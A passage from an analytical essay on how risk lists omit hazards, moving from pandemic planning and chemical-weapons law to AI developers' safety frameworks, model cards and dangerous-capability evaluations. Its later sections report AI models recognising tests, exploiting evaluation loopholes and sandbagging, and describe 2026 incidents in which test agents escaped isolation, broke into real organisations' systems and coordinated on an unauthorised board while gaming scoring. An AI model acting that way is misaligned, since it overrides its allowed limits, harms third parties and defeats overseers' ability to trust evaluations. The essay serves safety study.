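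It was sensible for the planners to put influenza first, since it had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, but they also had good reason to plan for something else. SARS, which like Covid-19 is caused by a coronavirus, had spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003, and British officials had run an exercise in 2016 about MERS, a related disease. The planners could have asked what would happen if a disease like these spread more easily, without predicting Covid-19 itself.

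The inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios, holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and bringing in outsiders to challenge official assumptions. Those reforms should help with hazards that experts can imagine but planners neglect, though less with hazards that the outsiders haven't considered either.

The World Health Organization (WHO) had tried another approach in 2018, when it added "Disease X" to its list of priority diseases for research. The name stands for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people. Like line 26 of the plant's register, this is a catch-all, but the WHO attached preparatory work to it because some preparations are useful against many diseases. Researchers can develop a way of making vaccines and later adapt it to a new virus, or agree in advance on how to run clinical trials during an epidemic.

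Governments couldn't learn from the Disease X entry how likely such a disease was or how much to spend on it, and adding the entry didn't prevent the failures of 2020. In 2024 the WHO's experts recommended studying whole families of viruses and bacteria, so that research on one member could help with an unknown relative. This approach helps most if the next pathogen belongs to a family that scientists already know.

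### Chemical weapons

When a legal list omits something, a court may conclude that the drafters meant to exclude it. Lawyers call this principle *expressio unius*, from a Latin phrase meaning that to mention one thing is to exclude the other. Legislators can prevent that reading by stating how omissions should be interpreted. The Ninth Amendment to the US Constitution, a response to the kind of worry that Iredell raised, provides that listing certain rights does not deny others that the people retain.

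The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, solves the problem by not limiting its prohibition to the chemicals it lists. The treaty's three schedules name chemicals and families of chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors may check. Its definition of a chemical weapon is much wider, covering any toxic chemical, and any precursor used to make one, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

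Chlorine appears on none of the schedules because industry uses it in enormous quantities, for purposes that include treating drinking water. Using it to poison people is still a violation, but someone who applied the closed-world assumption to the schedules would conclude that it is allowed.

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules didn't list the agent, although officials and scientists had known about Novichoks for years. The attack still violated the treaty, because its general purpose criterion bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon.

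In November 2019, the treaty's member states agreed to add Novichok agents to the first schedule, which has the strictest controls. The additions took effect in June 2020 and were the first in the treaty's history. Using Novichoks as weapons was already illegal, but the additions required governments to declare any permitted production and keep it within tight limits, and they allowed routine inspections.

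The treaty needs both the criterion based on purpose and the schedules. The criterion can cover a chemical that nobody has invented yet, but inspectors can't routinely check every toxic chemical or know a manufacturer's intentions. The schedules give them particular substances to check, but go out of date. A government could comply with every declaration rule while secretly working on an unlisted agent. That work would be illegal, but routine inspections would be less likely to uncover it.

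Safety managers can use only part of this solution, because a law can decide which weapons are illegal but not which chemicals react. A law can still make companies responsible for unlisted hazards, which gives them a reason to look for those hazards.

### Hindsight and selection

These cases make official lists look worse than they probably are, because people study a list closely after a disaster. Suppose experts write 1,000 lists, 100 of which omit a serious hazard, and five of those omissions lead to disasters within ten years. Investigators will examine those five lists and find that all of them are defective, but they won't examine the 900 lists that omitted no serious hazard.

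In the same example, no disaster followed the other 95 defective lists in those ten years, so they look just like the 900 good ones. Someone who judged all the lists by whether disaster had followed would conclude that 99.5 per cent were adequate, when the true figure is 90 per cent. Studying only disasters makes omissions seem more common than they are, while treating every uneventful year as proof of a good list makes them seem rarer.

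Of the four cases, nuclear power comes closest to avoiding both mistakes, because engineers count the reactor-years without accidents as well as the accidents. The Chemical Safety Board's 167 incidents have no matching count of accident-free operation. More than half involved chemicals the rules didn't cover, but that doesn't show how often an unlisted chemical causes an accident, or whether listed ones would have caused more without the rules. If a rule prevents accidents with the chemicals it covers, the share of accidents that involve other chemicals will rise even if the regulator chose its list well.

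Hindsight also distorts these comparisons. Once people know what went wrong, they notice the warnings that pointed to it more readily than the hundreds that came to nothing. Investigators can nearly always find a memo, an exercise or a journal article that mentioned the hazard. To judge the planners fairly, they would need to know how many equally serious warnings the planners had received at the time and what acting on all of them would have required.

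This may also explain why so many of the missing hazards were already known to someone. Perhaps most dangerous omissions really are known hazards that a committee rejected, underestimated or placed outside its scope, but these are also the easiest omissions to document because they leave written evidence. If a disaster had a cause that nobody had considered, investigators would find no warnings and might reasonably decide that the people who wrote the list had done nothing wrong.

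Researchers could avoid much of this by choosing the lists before they know the outcomes. They could take every hazard study a regulator received in a given year and follow the plants for a decade, recording near misses as well as accidents. For each event, they would check whether the study had listed that kind of accident in enough detail to prompt a safeguard. This approach would include the lists that worked, though it would still miss hazards too rare to appear in ten years.

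## Which risks AI developers' written frameworks cover

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the severe risks it tracks and explains what it will do about them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one of the earliest in September 2023, and many other developers followed after a 2024 summit in Seoul at which companies promised to write them. The lists of risks are too new to compare with a decade of later events, but readers can already check which risks are on them, why the companies left others out, and whether any company has promised to look for more.

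### From threshold to safeguard

A framework divides severe risks into a few categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and sets at least one threshold in each, usually something a model might be able to do. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Once a model reaches it, the company applies protections, including filters on dangerous requests and security against theft of the model.

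*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an "if-then" relationship between risk and protection. If a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of protection must reach a matching level, and a developer that can't achieve this should pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy worked this way, and such frameworks later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

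A risk outside a framework's categories has no threshold, so by default the framework requires no response to it. For example, if a company's framework covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, it doesn't require the company to act when a new model turns out to be far better than the last one at persuading people to hand over their savings.

The company may still act under other rules. Anthropic, for instance, uses its usage policy and its research on social effects to address harms that are not catastrophic. Some safeguards also work against risks that nobody listed. Security against theft, for example, helps no matter what the thief plans to do with the model. Other safeguards are narrower, such as a filter for questions about pathogens, which doesn't prevent fraud.

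### What twelve frameworks cover

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 per cent on a criterion if it doesn't mention the practice and 100 per cent if it meets the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

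Nine of the twelve companies tracked between two and four kinds of risk. These were usually cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most companies didn't explain why they left out other risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10 per cent for documenting their reasons.

Companies scored even lower on commitments to find risks that nobody has named yet. Nine scored 0 and the other three scored no more than 10 per cent. Amazon and G42 noted that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process designed to find them.

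A few companies had firmer plans for identifying new kinds of risk after a model's release. Meta and Cohere each scored 50 per cent for having such a process, though Cohere's was mostly about security flaws. Meta described workshops and exercises to imagine new threats, and allowed for adding "entirely new risk domains". But its process applies only when a model could enable someone to carry out a harmful scenario from start to finish, so it could miss a model that makes one step much easier.

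OpenAI had gone further in its first framework, from 2023, acknowledging that its risk categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive" and committing staff to finding new ones. Stelling and colleagues cite this as evidence that the gap has not always existed.

### Reasons for leaving a risk out

Cohere's framework leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk that AI will act autonomously or copy itself. Cohere is unusual in explaining why. It considers studies of how likely these risks are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency", and it also points to a lack of clear threat models.

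If Cohere thinks the studies are poor, it can't treat their failure to establish a danger as strong evidence that the risks are small. Suppose someone gives one of these risks a 10 per cent chance of being real, and thinks research this immature would produce convincing evidence of a real risk only one time in ten. The lack of convincing evidence then lowers the probability to 9.1 per cent. If the research were good enough to produce such evidence eight times in ten, the probability would fall to 2.2 per cent.

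Cohere may be making the narrower claim that these risks aren't worth planning for until the evidence improves. That could be reasonable for a company whose models are far from having such abilities. But the quality of the studies doesn't establish that waiting is safe. Cohere would need to show that, for example with evidence that warning signs would appear long before any serious harm.

OpenAI and Meta say a risk belongs in their frameworks if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new (meaning that AI adds to an existing danger), and either instantaneous or irremediable. Stelling and colleagues note that neither company explains which of these criteria the excluded risks fail to meet.

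Measurability is the most questionable of these criteria. It makes sense for setting a threshold, because nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold they can't measure. But a risk that no one knows how to measure can still be large. Excluding it for this reason reflects the limits of a company's tests, so the company shouldn't treat the exclusion as evidence that the risk is small.

### What the scores leave out

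The study covers written commitments, and companies may do more or less than they promise. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues gave it no credit for this because the practice wasn't in its framework and might have been a single experiment. Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok 4 model without safety documentation, despite having committed to share its test results.

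A reader who concludes from a score of 0 that a company never looks for unknown risks is inferring this from the framework's silence. The strength of that inference depends on whether a company that did look would say so in its framework. Many probably would, since it would reflect well on them, but a lawyer might advise against it because a written promise can create legal liability.

Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality, and that scoring took judgement. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Most of the benchmark comes from earlier work that shares an author with the study, so a company with a different idea of good risk management might reasonably dispute its score. These problems affect the ranking more than the finding about unknown risks, where all 12 companies scored close to zero and anyone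 can check the published reasons.

### How the lists have changed

The companies have changed their risk categories in different ways. OpenAI tracked persuasion in 2023 but dropped it from its April 2025 framework, which tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. That framework also named several "research categories", including autonomous replication and sandbagging (when a model hides its abilities during tests). OpenAI planned to study these but had not set thresholds for them, so they did not trigger the safeguards that a tracked category would.

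Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that it was the only company to cover all four of the domains they suggested. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were building similar products, so manipulation probably hadn't become less dangerous at one and more dangerous at the other. A reader who saw only OpenAI's list could have concluded that manipulation wasn't a severe risk, even though Google DeepMind listed it as one.

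Anthropic revised its policy several times in 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic training to produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- being in a position to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automating or dramatically speeding up research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

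None of these is specifically about cyberattacks. Anthropic covers them in a separate compliance framework, published in December 2025 to meet California's rules. It says it wants to keep its main policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and handle legal requirements elsewhere. A risk missing from one of a company's lists may therefore be on another, just as a plant might leave ladder falls out of its process study but include them in its workplace safety records.

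The two documents may not offer equal protection, however. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models the company uses only internally.

Developers may also test only the parts of a listed risk that are easier to measure. Anthropic's research threshold covers several fields, but the company currently tests only for AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. It argues that faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other threats, which is a good reason to start there. But a test result about AI research wouldn't show whether a model could speed up weapons development.

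Listing a risk no longer guarantees a fixed response either. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits the company to pausing on its own. Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued.

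Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a separate claim in its case that misaligned AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Stating this explicitly is better than leaving readers to assume that the company has considered every important pathway, because critics can then challenge the claim directly. But the claim covers only the ways in which one listed danger could arise, so it can't establish that the list of dangers is complete.

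### How the law treats unlisted risks

The European Union and California both ask large developers for frameworks, but they treat unlisted risks differently. Developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a code of practice published in July 2025. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also run a process to identify other systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

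California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a closed list. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If thousands of criminals each used AI to cheat one victim, the total loss could exceed $1 billion without any single incident qualifying.

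The European approach, like the general duty in the US Clean Air Act, covers hazards that aren't on a list. This gives developers a reason to search for unlisted risks, but a regulator still has to judge how well they searched. California's definition is easier to apply, but it is also easier for developers to satisfy without searching beyond the listed risks.

California can also fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The penalty should make companies take their promises more seriously, but it could also lead them to leave out promises they might fail to keep, such as a promise to look for risks nobody has thought of.

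Proposals for new laws also tend to start from named risks. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. The proposal would also give independent evaluators access similar to employees'. These evaluators might notice other dangers, if their instructions allowed them to pursue and report what they found.

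### What developers write on model cards

Frontier frameworks leave most everyday harms to other documents, such as model cards, the short descriptions that developers publish with their AI models. In July 2024, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards for *The AI Model Risk Catalog* from Hugging Face, a website where people share models.

Only 64,116 cards, or 14 per cent, had a section related to risk, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the template's request for information in place. Some of the others only referred readers to another card. A risk section that nobody seems to have filled in is no evidence that the model is safe.

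Copying was also common. After removing duplicates, Rao and colleagues had 2,672 cards with distinct risk sections. Someone who saw the same three risks on a thousand cards might think that a thousand developers had independently found no other risks, when most had copied one developer's list. The same problem occurs in a less extreme form when two engineering teams use the same checklist, which makes their registers look more complete than they are.

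The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the risks and sort them into seven categories. They compared the results with 967 risks from a repository of academic and industry work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and with 869 events in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm. Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44 per cent of the risks they mentioned) and technical failures (37 per cent). Those categories accounted for 27 and 24 per cent of incidents, so the developers' concerns were well founded. The table compares the shares for the other five categories:

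| Kind of risk | Share of developers' risks | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Economic, social and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance on AI and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15 per cent of incidents, or about 130. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook such harms, perhaps because the harms depend on how people choose to use a model. The evidence is much stronger for developers, who gave malicious use a share less than a fifth as large as its share of incidents. The researchers' share was only five percentage points below the incident share.

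Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because a list of risks isn't a forecast of how often each will happen. A researcher who describes ten kinds of economic harm and one kind of fraud hasn't claimed that economic harm is ten times as common. The incident database depends on what journalists report, and they are more likely to notice a deepfake scam than a slow rise in inequality. It also can't include disasters that haven't happened, which are the main focus of the frontier frameworks.

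The cards listed some risks too vaguely to be useful. One developer warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces". Many scams use technology that does this, but the warning doesn't identify who might be harmed or how. A developer who read it wouldn't know which safeguard to add, so counting it as coverage of fraud would be generous.

### The case for short lists

Companies have good reasons to track only a few risks. Each category needs specialists, tests and safeguards, and a company that spread the same effort over 50 categories might do all of them badly. Anthropic says it keeps its policy narrow to stay focused. If the tracked risks are by far the worst, a company could also reasonably accept some gaps in its coverage of other risks.

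Short lists with clear thresholds also make companies easier to hold accountable. Outsiders can check whether a company applied a particular safeguard after a model passed a particular test, but they would find it much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to consider every serious risk.

This argument is weaker in practice because many of the thresholds are vague. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25 per cent for defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it would accept. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but version 3.0 of its framework refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anthropic says it can't yet describe in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, although its threshold for AI research does use a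 doubling of the pace of progress. A company with thresholds this loose still has the drawback of a short list but doesn't get the main benefit.

A company can also combine clear thresholds with a wider search for risks. It could keep four tracked categories and have a small team look for a fifth, much as OpenAI planned in 2023. The team would only need the authority to add a risk to the main list when the evidence justified it, without setting a threshold for every idea it considered.

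### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that company frameworks reduce complicated risks to a few coarse categories and concentrate on misuse and certain technical abilities. This can miss harms that arise when several abilities, or several AI systems, interact. They propose a much broader search for risks, adapted from the scenario analysis that engineers use for nuclear plants.

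The search begins with the properties of the AI system and the places where it could do harm. In what Wisakanto and colleagues call aspect-oriented hazard analysis, assessors work through four groups:

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as psychology or biochemistry
- affordances, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act, such as an internet connection
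- impact domains, the parts of people's lives, society and the natural world that could suffer.

A taxonomy divides each group into progressively narrower headings, down to individual hazards. The assessors take one heading at a time.

Suppose researchers are studying an assistant that can send emails, and are now considering its knowledge of psychology. They begin with a bottleneck analysis, asking what harm would be possible if the assistant knew as much psychology as it plausibly could and everything else stayed the same. A catalogue of hacking techniques may remind them of phishing, and they realise that the assistant could write a different deceptive message for each victim.

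Next they consider harm from both competence and incompetence. The assistant could succeed at something harmful, such as a convincing scam, or fail at something useful, such as recognising that a user is in distress. Wisakanto and colleagues think harmful successes are harder to predict, because ordinary tests mostly check whether a system makes mistakes.

The assessors can then combine aspects in pairs. An AI system that knows psychology might produce one persuasive letter, but if it also has email access, it could produce a million. There are too many combinations of three or more to check them all, so for those the assessors rely on known examples and their own ideas.

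They turn each hazard into a scenario by tracing the steps from the assistant to the harm. They also work backwards, starting from an outcome such as thousands of people losing their savings and asking what would have to happen first. For each scenario they choose one of six levels of severity and one of nine levels of likelihood. They can estimate the likelihood by breaking it into steps:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

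Multiplying invented probabilities of 20, 10 and 5 per cent gives 0.1 per cent. A standard table then converts severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. Team members make separate estimates, discuss large differences, and use the highest estimate that still seems justified, to avoid understating the risk. The final report card shows the highest level found for each group of aspects, and the assessors keep a log of their evidence and assumptions.

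This method could have led a developer to identify fraud as a risk even if nobody had thought to include a category for it. It also requires assessors to write down why they think a scenario is unlikely, which a list of categories does not. But covering more risks means examining each in less depth. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

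The answers may be very rough. If each of the three probabilities in the example should be three times higher, the true risk is 27 times the estimate, or 2.7 per cent. Wisakanto and colleagues use wide bands for likelihood partly to avoid false precision, but wide bands can't correct a wrong guess about something that has never happened.

The method can't guarantee a complete list either. Wisakanto and colleagues write that no one can list every way AI could cause harm, and they treat the hazards in their taxonomy as examples for assessors to add to. The report card includes only scenarios that somebody has written down. If the assessors miss the worst one, the highest risk level on the card may be too low, and readers won't be able to tell from the card.

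The 2025 paper reports favourable comments from experts, but its workbook was an early version still in initial user testing. A proper trial would have teams assess the same AI system, some with the taxonomy and some without, and then check both sets of findings against problems that emerged later. Comparing only teams that used the taxonomy would be less informative, because they would all be working from the same checklist.

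## What negative AI evaluations and the incidents of 2026 show

Once a developer decides which risks to track, it tests its models for the abilities that would make those risks real. Researchers call these tests dangerous-capability evaluations. If the tests detect none of these abilities, the developer may cite the results as a reason to release the model.

A capability can be missing from a safety report because testers looked for it and didn't find it, or because nobody looked. Only the first is evidence that the capability is absent, but someone who reads just the conclusion can't tell which happened.

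A good report lists the capabilities that weren't tested. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial language models for how much they know about chemical and biological hazards, how consistently they refuse when someone keeps pressing, and how usable their answers are when they comply. They state that they left out autonomous work over long periods, coordination among several agents, and action in the physical world. Readers therefore know that a good result has no bearing on what a group of agents built on the same model might do. Models with similar knowledge also differed markedly in how consistently they refused under pressure, so one test can't substitute for another.

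Developers don't always know what their evaluations leave out. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, cites this as a case where a company's evaluations missed a serious problem. OpenAI later said that its pre-release checks had included no specific test for flattery.

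### The inability argument

The most direct argument from negative results to safety is that a model is safe to release because it can't cause serious harm. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this an inability argument and compares it to saying that a robber won't steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. In a control argument, the robber is an adult in jail, and the diamond may be just as safe, but only as long as the jail holds.

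The inability argument has six premises. A negative test result directly supports only one of them, that the model can't do the test tasks.

| Premise | Testers looked and found nothing | Nobody tested |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have identified the ways the model could cause serious harm | Met for this way | Unsupported |
| A model that can't do the test tasks can't cause the harm | Needs separate evidence | No test task exists |
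| The model can't do the test tasks, even after extra training on them | Supported by the result | No result exists |
| The extra training would have brought out the ability if the model had it | Needs separate evidence | No training took place |
| The model will stay incapable for as long as people use it | Needs separate evidence | Unsupported |
| Testers are about as good at finding harmful strategies as users and the model itself | Matters little for this way | Unsupported, and the argument depends on it |

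Directly testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon would be dangerous, so testers use substitute tasks, such as a biology exam. A model that fails the exam probably couldn't help much with a weapon, but someone has to show that the exam measures the relevant ability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of research on whether AI could escape human control, reports that many evaluations don't clearly define the property they claim to measure.

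Extra training matters because a model may fail a task that it could do with better instructions, and a more advanced model might deliberately hide that it can do the task. *Safety Cases* treats training on human demonstrations as the best available check for hidden abilities, but says researchers don't understand well when it works.

The formula for a missing register entry also applies to a negative AI evaluation. Suppose someone gives a new model a 30 per cent chance of having a dangerous ability. If it does, there is a 90 per cent chance that the test task depends on that ability and an 80 per cent chance that the extra training brings it out. Coverage is then 72 per cent, and a negative result lowers the probability to 11 per cent. If the training works only 40 per cent of the time, a negative result lowers it to 22 per cent. If nobody runs the test, it stays at 30 per cent.

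Test coverage can also fall from one generation of models to the next. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) describes a scenario in which AI spreads through the economy while the quality of testing rapidly declines. Officials in that scenario should expect some systems to have already passed the danger thresholds, especially if models can underperform on purpose. A long series of negative results is therefore reassuring only if the tests have kept up with the models.

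Developers can allow for weak tests by showing that a model fails even much easier versions of the task. *Safety Cases* calls this a margin of safety. GPT-2, an early language model, was so far from being able to run a cyberattack that nobody needed a precise test. But the margin shrinks as models improve. According to *Safety Cases*, any system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities.

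For harms that nobody tested, the argument depends on how good the testers were at thinking of them. *Safety Cases* concedes that "red teams will inevitably miss threat vectors" (ways to cause harm), and requires only that red teams be about as good at finding them as the people who might misuse the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) sets a similar condition, that evaluators consistently outperform attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. These conditions are more realistic than requiring a complete list of threat vectors, because a strategy that no attacker finds does no harm. But they are much harder to meet if the model itself can devise strategies that neither testers nor attackers have considered.

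In some versions of the argument, the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a system can't cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, and lists the model's refusals in tested scenarios as support. But a model may be able to fulfil a request it refuses, and someone who modifies the model may be able to remove the refusals. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) is more careful. It sketches an inability argument as a set of capability limits that the model doesn't cross, and says that such an argument might not be sound. Even with perfect evidence for each limit, the argument would cover only the limits on the list.

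### A laboratory trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a large trial to test whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that someone could misuse. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together model part of the work of making a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had used a model. The companies' safety filters were switched off, so they can't explain the outcome.

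Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without language models and 40.4 per cent with them. Only 6.6 per cent of the internet group succeeded, and at that rate the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 12 per cent.

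A trial like this would find no significant difference 64 per cent of the time if the odds had doubled, and about 95 per cent of the time if there were no effect. Someone who had thought those two possibilities equally likely, and then learned only that the trial found no significant difference, should therefore lower the probability of a doubling from 50 to about 40 per cent. The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence against a doubling, because they slightly favoured the internet group.

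Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5 per cent probability that the models helped at least a little. People with language models were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

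The trial suggests that mid-2025 models very probably did not turn ordinary beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, and probably did not raise success at a typical task by more than a factor of 2.6. But a modest benefit fits the evidence better than no benefit, and a few people could have benefited much more than the average. Most participants were undergraduates, and all of them worked alone, so the results can't show how much a trained scientist or a team would gain. The trial also left out several parts of a real project.

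Participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. Some hardly used them, and 40 per cent never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. People who used the models more didn't do better at the one task where the researchers could check this, so greater use alone might not have helped, though more skilled use might have.

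The result also reflects the models available during the study. Participants began with models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28 of their 39 days in the laboratory. By October 2026 those models were more than a year old. An inability argument for a newer model needs evidence about that model. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier AI.

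Language models helped beginners much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to the models raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about four. The laboratory trial would have had a more than 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect that large. A developer that used only the computer tasks would therefore probably have overestimated how much the models helped in the laboratory. That mistake would have led to too much caution, but a badly chosen substitute for laboratory work can just as easily lead a developer to miss a real danger.

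### What expert reviews say about ruling out harm

Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, summarised the views of researchers who had met in Singapore that April. They concluded that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour", and noted that developers often discover unexpected abilities only after release. In one example, a model gave dangerous instructions when people put the request in an unusual form. Nobody had noticed this before the model was released.

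The 2026 edition repeats the conclusion and adds that the worst behaviour testers find is usually a lower bound on the worst behaviour possible, so most evaluations tend to underestimate the risk. Negative results can still substantially lower the probability of a harm, but a probability of 11 per cent after testing is far too high for a harm that could kill thousands of people.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reports that testing before release has become harder to do reliably. Models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives the example of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being evaluated, and concluded that its tests couldn't provide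 reliable evidence about how the model would really behave.

Apollo's decision follows the principle behind CORNEA, the condition from the debate about suffering. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, its good behaviour in a test would look the same whether or not it was safe. Testers who can't rule out that possibility learn little from good behaviour, though they could still learn from bad behaviour.

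According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help beginners develop weapons. In effect, these companies replaced an inability argument for those models with a control argument. That is reasonable if the safeguards work, but the companies then need evidence that they do.

### Evaluations that reached real organisations

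In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, and then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. The main cause was a powerful model built for internal research and run with reduced safeguards.

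OpenAI said the agents weren't trying to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers that would help them pass the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later judged that they seemed more interested in how the scoring worked than in the answers. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and coordinated it on an unauthorised message board.

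METR wrote its 91-page analysis with the research group Redwood, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. So if the analysis mentions no other attack in June, that isn't evidence that none happened.

Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations going back to April. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites the reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, along with one from the UK's AI Security Institute on "unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing".

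After July, nobody could make an inability argument about cyberattacks for the OpenAI model. The safety of the evaluation had always depended instead on a control argument, that the agents couldn't get out of the test environment, and that argument failed.

The failure also exposed a conflict between testing a model thoroughly and testing it safely. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, because they might otherwise mistake a refusal for an inability, but this makes the test more dangerous. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that the safeguards in the company's products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. If that is right, the model had stronger safeguards when customers used it than when researchers tested its ability to attack computers.

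### Whether earlier documents had named the hazard

These incidents can test the lists of hazards that experts had written beforehand. A list anticipated an incident only if it named the capability involved, how that capability caused harm, and the setting.

Experts had named the capability. In 2024, *Safety Cases* included a scenario in which AI systems gain unauthorised access to a laboratory's servers. In 2025, Tegmark and colleagues listed cyberattacks and evading oversight among the abilities that could let AI escape human control. Most company frameworks also tracked cyberattacks.

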